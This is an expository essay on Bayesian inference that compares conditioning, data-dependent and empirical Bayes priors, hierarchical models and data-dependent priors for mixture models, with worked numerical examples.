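Some subjective Bayesians require something weaker than conditioning. Goldstein, who assesses the Bayesian approach from a subjectivist viewpoint in *Subjective Bayesian Analysis*, has long worked with a principle called temporal sure preference. It says that if you are certain that you will not prefer gamble K to gamble J at some later time, you should not strictly prefer K to J now. Under this form of temporal coherence, the conditional distribution p(θ | A) is a forecast of what you will think after seeing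 A. You may end up thinking something else, perhaps because the data prompt an idea that had not occurred to you, as long as you could not have predicted the direction of the change.

The recomputing analyst fails even this test. Suppose she compares the $100 ticket that pays if θ is within 0.46 of 1 with a promise of whatever she will think the ticket is worth after batch B. She is certain to be indifferent between the two once batch B arrives, but she now values the ticket at $69.60 and the promise at $66.90, so she strictly prefers the ticket. She fails because she can foresee the revision. She would not violate Goldstein's principle if she had meant to condition and then discovered, on seeing batch B, that she had misunderstood how the instrument worked.

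### A test that needs no second batch

The diachronic argument does not apply to an analyst who sets her prior from the data, updates once and stops. *On Finitely Additive Priors, Coherence, and Extended Admissibility* (Heath and Sudderth, 1976) provides a test that covers her, in the form of a game with three players. A master of ceremonies picks a value of θ, generates data from it and shows the data to a bookie and a gambler. The bookie then posts odds on θ, and the gambler places a finite number of bets at those odds. Finally, the master of ceremonies reveals θ, and the bookie and gambler settle the bets.

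The analyst acts as the bookie and sets the odds from her posterior. Her rule for turning data into odds is incoherent if the gambler has a strategy whose expected winnings exceed some fixed positive amount for every θ, even if he might lose a particular game.

The gambler bets against the 95% interval of the analyst with eight observations. Her posterior is N(sample mean, 1/9), so the interval extends 0.653 either side of the sample mean. But the sample mean has variance 1/8 around θ, so an interval of that width contains θ only 93.5% of the time. This holds for every θ, because the difference between the sample mean and θ has the same distribution whatever θ is. At her odds, a ticket that pays $1 if θ lies outside the interval costs 5 cents. It pays about 6.5 cents on average, so the gambler expects a profit of about 1.5 cents per ticket.

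Heath and Sudderth prove that a posterior rule passes the test exactly when a single prior generates the posterior for every possible dataset. A rule generated by one prior passes because every bet is fair given the data, so the gambler's expected winnings, averaged over datasets and over θ according to that prior, are zero. The expected winnings therefore can't exceed a positive amount for every θ. David Freedman and Roger Purves had already proved the result for finite sets of values and data, and Heath and Sudderth extended it to infinite ones.

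The theorem shows what is wrong with the analyst's posterior even when she never sees a second batch. For any one dataset, the prior she used for it gives her answer, but no single prior gives her answers for all the datasets she might have seen. Osiewalski's reinterpretation, a flat prior with negatively correlated observations, does not solve this problem here, because the game keeps her stated sampling model and the master of ceremonies draws the observations independently.

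Carrying the posterior forward doesn't solve her problem either. If she sets her prior from the first four observations and then conditions on the next four, her final 95% interval contains θ about 93.4% of the time. Her later updates are correct, but they start from a posterior that had already failed. An analyst who never recomputes her prior can therefore pass the first test and fail the second.

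The test is also more lenient than sequential coherence in one respect. An analyst who uses Jeffreys's Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior for a fixed number of tosses passes, because her posterior after every possible outcome comes from the same proper prior. Her prior would change if she tossed until the next head instead, but that doesn't affect the result, because each design counts as a separate game.

### How much a pass is worth

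Heath and Sudderth's test allows some priors that have no ordinary density, including the flat prior for a normal mean. To make sense of this prior, they require probabilities to add up only over finitely many events, whereas the standard theory also requires this for infinite sequences. Kass and Wasserman illustrate the idea by spreading probability evenly between −n and n and letting n grow. In the limit, the whole line still has probability one, but every bounded interval has probability zero. For the eight observations, the flat prior gives the posterior N(sample mean, 1/8), whose 95% interval contains θ exactly 95% of the time.

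But a flat prior does not always pass, even though it never changes with the data. Kass and Wasserman describe an example by Mervyn Stone involving a four-sided die with faces a, b, a⁻¹ and b⁻¹. Someone rolls the die many times and writes the results as a string, cancelling any a that lands next to an a⁻¹ and any b next to a b⁻¹. The remaining string is θ. One more roll, with another cancellation if needed, turns θ into x, and the task is to infer θ from x.

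The last roll cancels a symbol with probability 1/4 whatever θ is, since only one face is the inverse of the string's last symbol. If x is aa, then θ was a, aaa, aab or aab⁻¹, each with likelihood 1/4, and the last roll caused a cancellation in three of these cases. A flat prior on strings therefore gives cancellation a probability of 3/4, for this and every other x. A gambler can sell the analyst tickets on cancellation for 75 cents each and make 50 cents per ticket on average, because the tickets are worth an average of 25 cents. The data-centred prior cost its user only 1.5 cents per ticket, so a fixed improper prior can be much worse in this sense than a data-dependent one.

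Some posteriors that pass the coherence test are still poor. Suppose an analyst has one observation, with variance 1, of each of 100 unknown means and wants to estimate the sum of the squared means. She gives each mean a flat prior. Her posterior is coherent in Heath and Sudderth's sense, but if every mean is zero, her estimate of the sum averages 200. Charles Stein proved that the coverage of one-sided intervals for this sum falls towards zero as the number of means grows, provided the sum does not grow too fast. The gambler still has no strategy that wins for every θ, because her intervals are reasonable when the means are very far from zero. An empirical Bayes analyst would notice that the observations cluster around zero and tighten the prior, which helps with this problem but fails the test.

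Kass and Wasserman add that this kind of coherence can fail after conditioning on further information, and that it rules out only contradictions between averaging over θ and averaging over the data. Heath and Sudderth prove a parallel result for choosing actions, which matters later for methods that treat a posterior as a decision rule.

### Correcting a badly stated opinion

People often revise a prior because the results make them realise that it never expressed what they thought. A commenter on Error Statistics, the philosopher Deborah Mayo's blog, gives the example of an analyst who carelessly assumes that a mean is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. The data then show overwhelmingly that it is well above 100. Conditioning can never make those higher values probable, because her prior gave them no probability. Widening the prior and redoing the analysis seems plainly better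 than keeping a limit she never believed in.

Andrew Gelman generalises this in the same discussion. He regards a model as a placeholder. If its posterior makes no sense, the analyst must have information that she left out of the model, and she should improve the model and run it again. He objects to singling out the prior, since the likelihood depends just as much on judgement and analysts revise it all the time.

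The statistician Stephen Senn takes the opposite view, arguing that if any conceivable result would make you want to change your prior, it was the wrong prior, even for results that wouldn't make you want to change it. An analyst who keeps a placeholder prior because the data look fine claims too much certainty, because she reports the same posterior as someone who would have kept that prior whatever the data showed.

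Suppose the analyst starts with the prior N(0, 1) but would abandon it if the mean of her first four observations were more than two standard deviations from what she expected, which here means beyond about ±2.2. She could have expressed this doubt in advance by giving N(0, 1) a weight of 90% and the much wider N(0, 100) a weight of 10%.

| Mean of four observations | Posterior mean and variance with N(0, 1) | Posterior mean and variance with the mixture | Posterior weight on the wide prior |
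|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80, 0.200 | 0.80, 0.202 | 2% |
| 2 | 1.60, 0.200 | 1.62, 0.211 | 6% |
| 3 | 2.40, 0.200 | 2.58, 0.289 | 30% |
| 5 | 4.00, 0.200 | 4.98, 0.253 | 99.6% |

When the mean is 2, she keeps N(0, 1) and reports a variance of 0.200, although her full opinion gives 0.211. Senn is right about the direction of the error, but it is small here. When the mean is 5, updating the mixture leaves almost no weight on N(0, 1), so she does not need to discard it herself. Because the mixture is a fixed prior, batch-wise and joint updating still agree.

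I. J. Good recommended, roughly, that an analyst imagine all the results she might get and choose a prior she would accept in every case. Nobody can do this completely, and Good allowed that it may sometimes be reasonable to change a prior after seeing the actual results.

His device does suggest how to tell a correction from an adjustment. A correction replaces the stated prior with one the analyst would have accepted beforehand if she had thought about it more. The analyst who ruled out means above 100 could have spotted her mistake without any data. Centring the prior on the sample mean, by contrast, attributes to her a prior opinion of N(1, 1) if the observations average 1, and N(3, 1) if they average 3. She cannot have held both opinions before seeing the data, so the rule cannot be recovering what she thought.

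Senn also questions whether the prior deserves special status. He says that calculating a posterior from a prior is mathematically no better than asking someone for her posterior and working backwards to the prior, which he calls "downdating". Someone who sees eight observations averaging 2 and states the posterior N(2, 1/9) for θ can divide out the likelihood and recover the prior N(2, 1). The arithmetic is correct, but the recovered prior adds no information to her posterior and gives it no independent support.

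### What stops people from choosing the answer they want?

David Cox feared that revising a prior could make a surprising effect seem plausible after the fact, and an example from Goldstein shows how easily this could happen. Joan says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first, and Harry says he can foresee coin flips by extrasensory perception. Each is right 9 times out of 10. The likelihoods are identical, but Goldstein is fairly convinced by Joan and unconvinced by Harry, because he started with different opinions about their claims.

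If the alternative to guessing is a success rate that could equally well be anything from 0 to 1, nine correct answers favour that alternative by about 9.3 to 1. Someone who gave Harry's powers a chance of one in a million should raise it to about one in 107,000. If she instead changes her prior to one in ten because the result impressed her, the same data raise it to 51%. She has then counted the result twice, once in changing the prior and once in the likelihood.

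Goldstein's analysis includes the possibility that Harry is cheating or that the experiment is flawed. An analyst who forgot this possibility could reasonably add it afterwards, since she would have agreed before the first flip that a biased coin is much more likely than extrasensory perception. If she puts the chance of such a flaw at one in a thousand and thinks it would produce the same range of success rates, then after the nine correct answers a flaw is still a thousand times more probable than Harry's powers. She also makes this revision after seeing the data, but it doesn't make Harry's powers any easier to believe in.

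Mayo asked what would stop people from adjusting their priors to get the posterior they want. In a discussion on Error Statistics, a commenter replied that the same question arises in deductive logic. People sometimes give up a premise when it leads to a contradiction, and nobody concludes that they have abandoned logic. Similarly, someone can revise a prior and still rely on Bayes' rule. Mayo answered that a circular argument is also deductively valid, but it gives no reason to accept its conclusion because its premises already assume it.

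The comparison with logic shows that revising a prior need not mean rejecting Bayes' rule. But it doesn't answer Mayo's question, because coherence doesn't determine which prior to adopt, just as logic doesn't determine which premise to give up. Dennis Lindley wrote that he would modify a prior that led to an unacceptable posterior, but also that he did not know what it would mean for a prior to be "right". It is hard to see what such a modification would correct if a prior can't be wrong.

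Any limit therefore has to come from outside the formalism. Frequentists face the same temptation when they choose a hypothesis after looking at the data, and their methods require them to adjust the error rates they report. Mayo points out that Bayesians who do not calculate error rates have no such adjustment, and it isn't clear that they would have to mention the change of prior. Sander Greenland, a statistician who accepts data-based changes of prior in principle, calls their abuse "prior hacking" and would correct for the extra flexibility with frequentist methods. He thinks hacking through the choice of regression model is far more common than many researchers admit.

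James Berger has observed that experts usually state their priors after they have seen the data, so a rule against letting the results influence the prior at all would exclude much of current practice. A more modest safeguard is to show how much the revision matters. Goldstein recommends laying out the judgements behind a prior, so that readers can trace a disagreement to its source, and considering the range of priors that reasonable people might hold. In Harry's case, an analyst who reported both one in 107,000 and 51% would make it obvious that the higher figure came mostly from her change of prior rather than from the nine correct answers.

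## Does a hierarchical model restore the agreement?

An analyst who uses a hierarchical model restores sequential coherence by putting a prior on the hyperparameters as well as on θ, fixing both before seeing the data, and conditioning on the data as they arrive. The most common defence of empirical Bayes is that it approximates such a model with less computation. On this view, estimating the prior from the data is a computational shortcut, and the underlying prior stays fixed.

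### Type II maximum likelihood

I. J. Good gave this defence its classic form in the 1960s. Write η for the hyperparameters, such as the centre and spread of the insurer's distribution of accident rates, and ρ(η) for the prior on them, called the hyperprior. Bayes' rule gives

p(η | x) ∝ m(x | η) ρ(η),

where m(x | η) is the marginal likelihood of all the data for a given η. The posterior for one customer's rate θᵢ then averages over the remaining uncertainty about η:

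p(θᵢ | x) = ∫ p(θᵢ | xᵢ, η) p(η | x) dη.

Empirical Bayes replaces this average with p(θᵢ | xᵢ, η̂), where η̂ is usually the value that maximises m(x | η). Good called this type II maximum likelihood. Polson and colleagues explain his reasoning. If the hyperprior is nearly flat, η̂ lies close to the peak of p(η | x), and if that peak is narrow, averaging over η gives nearly the same result as using η̂ alone. The peak is usually narrow when there are many groups and each provides some information about η.

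Dennis Lindley reportedly said that the only thing worse than a frequentist is an empirical Bayesian, because the empirical Bayesian uses the data to pick a prior and then calculates as if the prior had come first. In 1981 he and J. J. Deely proposed "Bayes empirical Bayes", which puts a proper hyperprior on η and computes the full posterior. With this method, the insurer would still learn about each customer from all the others, which was the main attraction of empirical Bayes.

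### Eight groups

Suppose an analyst has one observation from each of eight groups, with xᵢ ~ N(θᵢ, 1) and θᵢ ~ N(μ, 1), and wants to estimate θ₁. The observations from groups 1 to 4 arrive first and average 1, with x₁ = 3. The observations from groups 5 to 8 arrive later and average 3.

Scott and Berger (2010) use this model to compare the two methods in *Bayes and Empirical-Bayes Multiplicity Adjustment in the Variable-Selection Problem*. If the analyst knew μ, her posterior for θ₁ would be N((x₁ + μ)/2, 1/2). Empirical Bayes sets μ to the average of the observations, so after the first batch she uses μ = 1 and gets N(2, 1/2). If she carries this posterior forward, groups 5 to 8 can't change it, because they affect her estimate of θ₁ only through μ, which she is treating as known. If she refits the model to all eight groups, μ becomes 2 and her estimate of θ₁ becomes 2.5. If she had started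 with groups 5 to 8 and kept their average as the centre of her prior, she would have estimated 3.

Suppose she gives μ a flat prior. Each observation varies around μ with variance 2, so after four groups her posterior for μ is N(1, 1/2). Her estimate of θ₁ is again 2, but its variance is 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.625, because it includes her uncertainty about μ. The second batch changes the posterior for μ to N(2, 1/4), which moves her estimate of θ₁ to 2.5, with variance 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.5625. Analysing all eight groups at once gives the same result. The table shows the posterior mean of θ₁, with the variance in brackets.

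| Method | After groups 1 to 4 | After both batches, carrying the posterior forward | All eight at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical Bayes | 2.0 (0.5) | 2.0 (0.5) | 2.5 (0.5) |
| Hierarchical, flat prior on μ | 2.0 (0.625) | 2.5 (0.5625) | 2.5 (0.5625) |

The hierarchical analyst has to carry forward the joint posterior of μ and θ₁. If she kept only N(2, 0.625) for θ₁, the second batch would again have no effect. As in the ordinary case, the batches must be independent given the parameters she carries forward, and here they are independent given μ and θ₁ together but not given θ₁ alone. Using the posterior from one batch as the prior for the next therefore works in a hierarchical model only if that posterior includes the hyperparameters.

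Her variances also satisfy the martingale condition. Before the second batch, she expects the variance of θ₁ to fall by 0.0625, which equals the variance of the change she expects in her estimate. An empirical Bayes analyst who plans to refit still violates the condition, as in the case of a single unknown mean.

In the earlier example with a single unknown mean, the gap between the routes shrank as observations accumulated. Here it may not, because x₁ is the only direct observation of θ₁. If thousands of further groups averaged 3, the hierarchical estimate of θ₁ would approach 3, while the empirical Bayes posterior mean from the first batch would stay at 2. Carrying that posterior forward is safe only if the first batch is large. With 400 groups in the first batch, the estimate of μ would have a standard error of about 0.07, and half of any error in it would carry over to the estimate of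 θ₁.

### Who chooses the hyperprior?

The flat prior on μ is not a probability distribution, but the agreement doesn't depend on it. With the prior N(0, 100) on μ, the estimate of θ₁ from all eight groups is 2.498, and with N(0, 1) it is 2.3. Each estimate is the same whether the groups are analyzed in one batch or two. Because the estimate changes with the hyperprior, the analyst still has to choose one.

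Rizzelli, Rousseau and Petrone (2026), in *Empirical Bayes in Bayesian learning*, point out that a hyperprior usually has its own settings, which people may also choose using the data. Suppose the analyst uses N(0, A) for μ and estimates A by maximising the marginal likelihood. The first four groups give A = 0.5, and all eight give A = 3.75. If she keeps A = 0.5 and updates on the second batch, she estimates θ₁ at 2.17. If she re-estimates A from all the data, she gets 2.44. The two estimates disagree again, though the gap of 0.27 is about half what it was when she estimated μ directly. To remove the gap entirely, she has to fix the prior at some level without using the data.

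### When the approximation is good

Drug safety monitoring is a favourable case. The statistician William DuMouchel developed a method for databases of adverse-event reports. It compares the number of reports linking each drug to each problem with the number expected from background rates, then shrinks the ratio towards values typical of the whole database. The prior has five hyperparameters, which he estimates by type II maximum likelihood from thousands of drug–event pairs. Polson and colleagues, who generally oppose empirical Bayes, say a full hierarchical analysis gives nearly identical answers in his applications, because so many pairs leave little uncertainty about the hyperparameters.

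Mathematical results on when the two methods agree often concern a different setting, with one unknown θ and a growing number of observations. In that setting, the hyperparameter λ is just a setting of the prior and has no true value to discover. Petrone, Rousseau and Scricciolo (2012), in *Bayes and empirical Bayes*, ask whether the empirical Bayes posterior and an ordinary posterior "merge", or become indistinguishable as data accumulate. They show that a weak form of merging holds exactly when the empirical Bayes posterior concentrates on the true value, whatever that value is. In one of their examples, any proper prior that gives every value some probability gives a posterior that concentrates on the true value, but an empirical Bayes posterior can put all its weight on an estimate that diverges to infinity.

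A stronger form of merging requires the largest difference between the probabilities that the two posteriors give to any event to shrink to zero. Their explanation of when this happens starts from an approximation for large samples,

m(x | λ) ≈ π(θ₀ | λ) × (a factor that does not involve λ),

where θ₀ is the true value and π(θ₀ | λ) is the prior density there. Maximising the marginal likelihood therefore selects the prior with the highest density at the truth, which they call the oracle choice. If that density is finite, then under fairly standard conditions the empirical Bayes posterior merges with the posterior from any continuous prior that is positive at θ₀. If some choice of λ makes the density infinite, the prior can collapse onto θ₀ and strong merging fails.

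The prior N(sample mean, 1) from the earlier example is safe by this test, because no normal density with variance 1 is higher than about 0.4. The prior can fail the test if the analyst instead fixes the centre at 0 and estimates the variance, because her estimate is zero whenever the sample mean lies within one standard error of 0. If θ is exactly 0, this happens 68% of the time, however large the sample. Estimating the scale g of Zellner's g-prior has the same defect when no covariate has an effect.

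A posterior stuck at 0 does no harm if θ is 0, but the analyst can't tell whether it is stuck there because θ is 0 or because the sample was too small. If θ is 0.3 and she has four observations with variance 1, her estimated prior variance is zero about 60% of the time. Refitting as data arrive would eventually correct the mistake, but carrying the posterior forward would make it permanent. The merging theorems describe an analyst who refits to all the data, so they don't rule out this permanent error.

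Merging is also a modest result, since ordinary posteriors from different smooth priors merge with one another too. Rizzelli and colleagues show that, when the prior does not collapse, the empirical Bayes posterior matches the posterior from the oracle prior most closely of these, and converges to it faster than to the usual large-sample normal approximation.

In the normal example, the oracle prior is N(θ₀, 1), centred on the truth. With n observations, its posterior mean differs from the empirical Bayes estimate by the sampling error divided by n + 1. For eight observations this is typically about 0.04, or an eighth of a posterior standard deviation. With the same data, a fixed prior centred two units from the truth gives a posterior mean that differs from the oracle's by 0.22, or two thirds of a posterior standard deviation. Measured in posterior standard deviations, the first gap shrinks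 like 1/n and the second like 1/√n.

This helps explain why empirical Bayes estimates often work well, but it is not quite Good's defence. An analyst could hold a hierarchical prior before seeing the data, but not the oracle prior, because stating the oracle prior requires knowing θ₀. Rizzelli and colleagues say they are only trying to understand a common practice, not advocating empirical Bayes over a hyperprior.

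### Updating the estimated prior one observation at a time

The insurer could avoid choosing a shape for its distribution of accident rates by putting a prior on the whole distribution. A common choice is the Dirichlet process, which is a probability distribution over distributions. Computing the posterior is slow, however, especially when there are several rates per customer. Favaro and Fortini (2026), in *Merging of Bayes and quasi-Bayes empirical Bayes procedures for Poisson compound decisions*, compare it with a shortcut called Newton's algorithm. After each customer's count, the algorithm replaces the current estimate G of the distribution with

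(1 − α) × G + α × (G updated by Bayes' rule on the new count),

where the weight α shrinks as more customers arrive.

This is the partial updating rule from Cripps's example with a shrinking weight, so the result can again depend on the order of the customers. Favaro and Fortini prove that the resulting rate estimates still merge with those from the Dirichlet process if the customers' rates come from one fixed distribution and lie between known positive limits.

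The guarantee for the shortcut, Newton's algorithm, is much weaker than for the Dirichlet process. The error in the predicted distribution of counts shrinks at least as fast as about log n/√n for the Dirichlet process, but the proved rate for Newton's algorithm is slightly slower than n^(−1/6), even with the best weights the theorem allows. Halving that bound takes more than 64 times as many customers. Both rates are upper limits on the error, and in simulations the two methods had similar accuracy while Newton's algorithm needed far less computation.

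### Where more groups do not help

Empirical Bayes can be a poor approximation even when its estimate of the hyperparameters is accurate. Suppose the analyst with eight groups wants to estimate the average of the eight true means. Her hierarchical posterior for this average has variance 1/8. Empirical Bayes gives 1/16, because it treats the eight means as independent, each with posterior variance 1/2. In the hierarchical model they are correlated, since an error in μ shifts all eight estimates in the same direction.

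Adding groups does not fix this. For any number of groups, the empirical Bayes variance for the average is half the hierarchical one. The estimate of μ improves, but the number of means that share its error grows just as quickly. Scott and Berger measure the gap using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. As groups are added, the divergence for θ₁ alone falls to zero, but the divergence for the full set of means approaches (1 − log 2)/2, or about 0.15. More observations within each group do help, and with ten the empirical Bayes variance for the average is 10/11 of the hierarchical one.

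The two methods can differ more sharply in variable selection. In the usual prior, each candidate variable enters the regression independently with the same unknown probability p. Type II maximum likelihood chooses p to maximise the marginal likelihood averaged over all possible models. Scott and Berger prove that the estimate of p is exactly 0 if the model with no variables has the highest marginal likelihood, and exactly 1 if the model with every variable does, however small the margin. The reason is the same as for the collapse to a point mass.

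Suppose there are two candidate variables, each included independently with prior probability p, and the marginal likelihoods are 1 for the empty model, 0.9 for each model with one variable, and 0.8 for the model with both. These data hardly distinguish the models. The marginal likelihood averaged over the prior on models is 1 − 0.2p, which is highest at p = 0, so empirical Bayes gives the empty model a posterior probability of 1. A uniform hyperprior on p gives it a posterior probability of 0.37.

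With that hyperprior, averaging over p leaves a fixed prior on the models. Every number of variables from 0 to m is equally likely, and the models of each size share that probability equally. This fixed prior can adjust to the data as well as an estimated one because its penalty for adding a variable depends on how many the model already has, and the data determine which of these penalties matters. With 30 candidates, the prior probability of the empty model is 30 times that of any given one-variable model, but that of a given nine-variable model is only 2.1 times that of a given ten-variable model.

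Hierarchical and empirical Bayes methods both guard against false discoveries. In one simulation, Scott and Berger mixed 10 real variables with 90 that had no effect. Giving every model the same prior probability produced 10 false positives. Both methods produced none, and they selected the same four of the 10 real variables.

With fewer candidates, the collapse to 0 or 1 was common. Scott and Berger simulated 75,000 datasets with 14 candidate variables at each of four sample sizes, drawing p uniformly. The empirical Bayes estimate of p was exactly 0 or 1 in 16% of datasets with 16 observations and in almost 15% with 60, so the larger samples barely helped. These simulations favoured the hierarchical analysis because they drew p from its own prior. But when Scott and Berger drew p mostly from values near 0 and 1, which made the uniform hyperprior badly wrong, the empirical Bayes estimate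 collapsed in nearly half the datasets.

The hierarchical method is not always more accurate. Scott and Berger also fixed p at 0.1 and, for each method, added up the errors in the 14 inclusion probabilities, measured against those that someone who knew p would calculate. The hierarchical method had a smaller median error (0.27 against 0.30) but a larger mean error (0.40 against 0.36), so it was usually closer to the right answer, though its large errors were larger.

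The choice can also change a study's conclusions even when no collapse occurs. Scott and Berger analysed economic growth in 30 countries with 22 candidate variables. The table gives the probability that each of the five leading variables belongs in the model.

| Variable | Hierarchical | Empirical Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| Located in East Asia | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| Share of land in the tropics | 0.727 | 0.653 |
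| Life expectancy in 1960 | 0.624 | 0.499 |
| Coastal population density in the 1960s | 0.518 | 0.379 |
| GDP in 1960 | 0.497 | 0.313 |

Keeping every variable with a probability above one half leaves four variables under the hierarchical analysis and two under empirical Bayes. Many readers of such a table would choose a model this way, although Scott and Berger don't recommend it.

### The dispute over "Bayesian empirical Bayes"

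In 2026 there was a public dispute over whether empirical Bayes needs a hyperprior. David Blei, a statistician and computer scientist at Columbia University, chose empirical Bayes as the topic of his Medallion Lecture for the Institute of Mathematical Statistics (IMS). IMS's *A Fresh Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026) announced the lecture for a conference in Boston that August. Polson and colleagues published their critique in May, based on the announcement and on papers by Blei and his co-authors.

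Their main target is a symmetry-based method from *Bayesian Empirical Bayes* (Wu, Weinstein and Blei, 2025). Classical empirical Bayes treats the groups as exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone first drew a distribution g at random and then drew each group independently from g. The unknown g serves as the prior. Wu and colleagues extend this idea to other symmetries. In a table of gene activity, for example, one might shuffle the genes and the patients separately, and a similar theorem describes g as a function, which they represent with a neural network. They estimate g by maximising the marginal likelihood and use the estimate as the prior.

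Polson and colleagues object that these theorems give the form of the prior but no way to learn it from a finite sample. Plugging in an estimate of g ignores the uncertainty about it, just as plugging in an estimate of μ does, and g is much more complicated. They also dislike the name, because Deely and Lindley's "Bayes empirical Bayes" put a prior on the hyperparameters and this method does not. They recommend putting a prior on g, such as a Dirichlet process.

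Wu and colleagues acknowledge the plug-in, describing empirical Bayes as Bayesian inference "with the mixing distribution collapsed to a point estimate". They credit Deely and Lindley with targeting the posterior of the unknown prior, and present their own method as a continuation of that programme because it also infers the prior. They justify using a point estimate on the grounds that it is easier to compute and that a single g generated the whole dataset, so the ideal posterior for g should concentrate on it as data accumulate. The August 2026 version of their paper lists the consistency of the estimate, and how much data it needs, as open questions.

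Their argument from concentration is reasonable for individual entries in a table. But the eight-group model is a simple case of their framework, and in that model empirical Bayes gives half the proper variance for the overall average, however many groups there are. So even if g concentrates, the method can understate the uncertainty in quantities that combine many entries.

Their simulations support the narrower claim. Their method had the lowest error of three empirical Bayes methods in 50 of 60 settings for recovering a table from noisy measurements. In one setting, its error was 11% above that of an oracle that knew the true g for a 20-by-20 table, but only 2% above for a 50-by-50 table. In another, it was still 32% above the oracle's for the larger table. These figures measure the accuracy of the posterior mean, so they do not show whether the reported uncertainty is right.

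Some of the critique applies to other methods. Bradley Efron, a leading advocate of empirical Bayes, popularised a formula for the posterior mean that needs only the marginal density m(x) of the observations. With noise of variance 1, it is

E(θ | x) = x + d log m(x)/dx.

An analyst can estimate m by smoothing the observed values, without specifying a prior. Polson and colleagues point out that the smoothed curve may not correspond to any prior. For example, the slope of the formula, 1 + d² log m(x)/dx², should equal the posterior variance, but it is negative wherever the smoothed curve bends down too sharply. In that case there is no hierarchical model for the method to approximate, so Good's defence does not apply. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating the prior itself.

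Another target is the "population posterior", which Blei and two co-authors proposed in 2015 for data that arrive in a stream. It averages the posteriors that many fresh samples from the same population would give. For eight observations from N(θ, 1) and a flat prior, each posterior has variance 1/8, but the average has variance 1/4 because their centres also vary from sample to sample. Polson and colleagues accept it as a tool for prediction but object to calling it a posterior, since it does not condition on the observed data.

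They also argue that modern computing has made the shortcut unnecessary, because adding a hyperprior now takes almost no extra computation. This seems too strong. Favaro and Fortini still find the full posterior demanding to compute, and Polson and colleagues acknowledge that samplers for their preferred prior can be slow to explore high-dimensional problems. They add that people still estimate that prior's overall scale from the data because a hyperprior for the scale is hard to specify.

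The same difficulty affects the work they present as a better approach, a 2006 paper by Blei, Jon McAuliffe and Michael Jordan that puts a Dirichlet process prior on the unknown distribution. Petrone and colleagues cite that paper as an example of empirical Bayes because it estimates the scale parameter of the Dirichlet process from the data.

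## Can good long-run performance justify a prior set from the data?

Some statisticians who set priors from the data treat the posterior as a way to produce estimates and intervals, and judge it by how those perform over repeated samples. They don't claim to be approximating a hierarchical model or any other fixed prior. Wasserman (2006), in *Frequentist Bayes is Objective*, argues that Bayesian procedures with good long-run performance are objective. On this view, losing sequential coherence matters only if it makes the estimates or intervals worse.

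### How fast the coverage error shrinks

Suppose an analyst has n observations from N(θ, 1) and reports an upper limit that exceeds θ with posterior probability 95%. Over repeated samples, the limit should exceed θ 95% of the time. The table shows how often it does under two priors.

| Observations | Fixed prior N(0, 1), when θ is 1 | Data-centred prior N(sample mean, 1), for any θ |
|---|---|---|
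| 8 | 91.8% | 94.0% |
| 32 | 93.2% | 94.7% |
| 128 | 94.1% | 94.9% |

Each time the sample size quadruples, the error in the first column roughly halves, so it shrinks like 1/√n. The error in the second column falls to about a quarter, so it shrinks like 1/n. Coverage with an error of order 1/n is called second-order correct.

By this standard the data-centred prior beats the fixed one, even though it fails Heath and Sudderth's coherence test (its 95% interval from eight observations has 93.5% coverage). But a flat prior beats both, because its interval limits are exact. The normal model therefore gives no reason to take the prior from the data. The case for doing so comes from models where the best fixed prior gives no posterior.

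### Why vague priors fail for mixtures

A mixture model describes data that come from several groups when nobody recorded which group each observation came from. In a simple example, each observation comes from N(0, 1) with probability 1/2 and otherwise from a second group, N(μ, 1), where μ is unknown.

It is always possible that the second group produced none of the observations, in which case the data contain no information about μ. So as μ moves away from the data, the likelihood levels off at a positive value instead of falling to zero, and a flat prior gives an improper posterior. Grazian and Robert (2017), in *Jeffreys priors for mixture estimation*, show that Jeffreys's rule also gives improper posteriors for mixtures in most cases.

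A proper but very wide prior does give a posterior, but often a bad one. Stoneking (2014), in *Bayesian inference of Gaussian mixture models with noninformative priors*, simulated 100 observations from an equal mixture of N(−1.25, 1) and N(1.25, 1), treating both means and both variances as unknown. With a moderately vague prior, the posterior for each mean had peaks near −1.25 and 1.25, as it should, because the group labels are interchangeable in the model. As the prior became vaguer, a third peak appeared near 0 and eventually dominated, because the posterior included assignments of all or nearly all the observations to one group. A wide prior here makes the posterior favour leaving a group empty over placing its mean near the data, just as a wide prior on the alternative makes a Bayes factor favour the null.

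A fixed prior can avoid the problem by linking the groups. *Bayesian Inference on Mixtures of Distributions* (2008) argues that this approach makes sense because the groups in a mixture are defined only in relation to one another. In one version, the prior on the overall location can be improper as long as the prior on the differences between the means is proper. Stoneking objects that someone still has to choose the prior on the differences, and that the choice is crucial.

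### Wasserman's prior

Wasserman (2000), in *Asymptotic inference for mixture models by using data‐dependent priors*, wanted to avoid both improper posteriors and subjective choices. Garthwaite, Elfadaly and Crawford, in *Constructing second-order data dependent probability matching priors from first-order probability matching priors*, give the core of his construction. He replaces the likelihood L with

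L*(θ) = L(θ) − inf L(θ),

where inf L(θ) is the lowest value that the likelihood reaches or approaches. In the simple mixture, this is the value it levels off at, the contribution from the case where the second group is empty. Subtracting it leaves only the cases where the second group produced at least one observation. L* falls to zero as μ moves away from the data, so even a flat prior gives a proper posterior.

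Using L* with a prior π is equivalent to using the ordinary likelihood with the prior

π(μ) × L*(μ)/L(μ).

The ratio L*/L is the probability, given μ and the data, that the second group produced at least one observation. This makes the prior data-dependent. Stoneking notes that Diebolt and Robert had done something equivalent in 1994 by changing their sampling algorithm so that every group always kept a minimum number of observations.

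Wasserman's main result is that, in some cases, only data-dependent priors give intervals with second-order correct coverage. The simple mixture shows how. For a model with one unknown parameter, Welch and Peers proved in 1963 that Jeffreys's prior gives second-order correct coverage, and no fixed prior of another shape does so at every value of the parameter. In this mixture, the Fisher information per observation levels off at 1/2 when μ is far from 0, because about half the observations then come from the second group. Jeffreys's prior is therefore almost flat there, and the posterior is improper. A proper fixed prior must have a different shape somewhere, and wherever it does, its coverage error is of order 1/√n.

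Multiplying Jeffreys's prior by L*/L avoids this dilemma. If the true μ is not 0, the ratio near it approaches 1 very quickly as data accumulate, so it barely affects coverage. The ratio falls to zero at values of μ far from the data, which makes the posterior proper.

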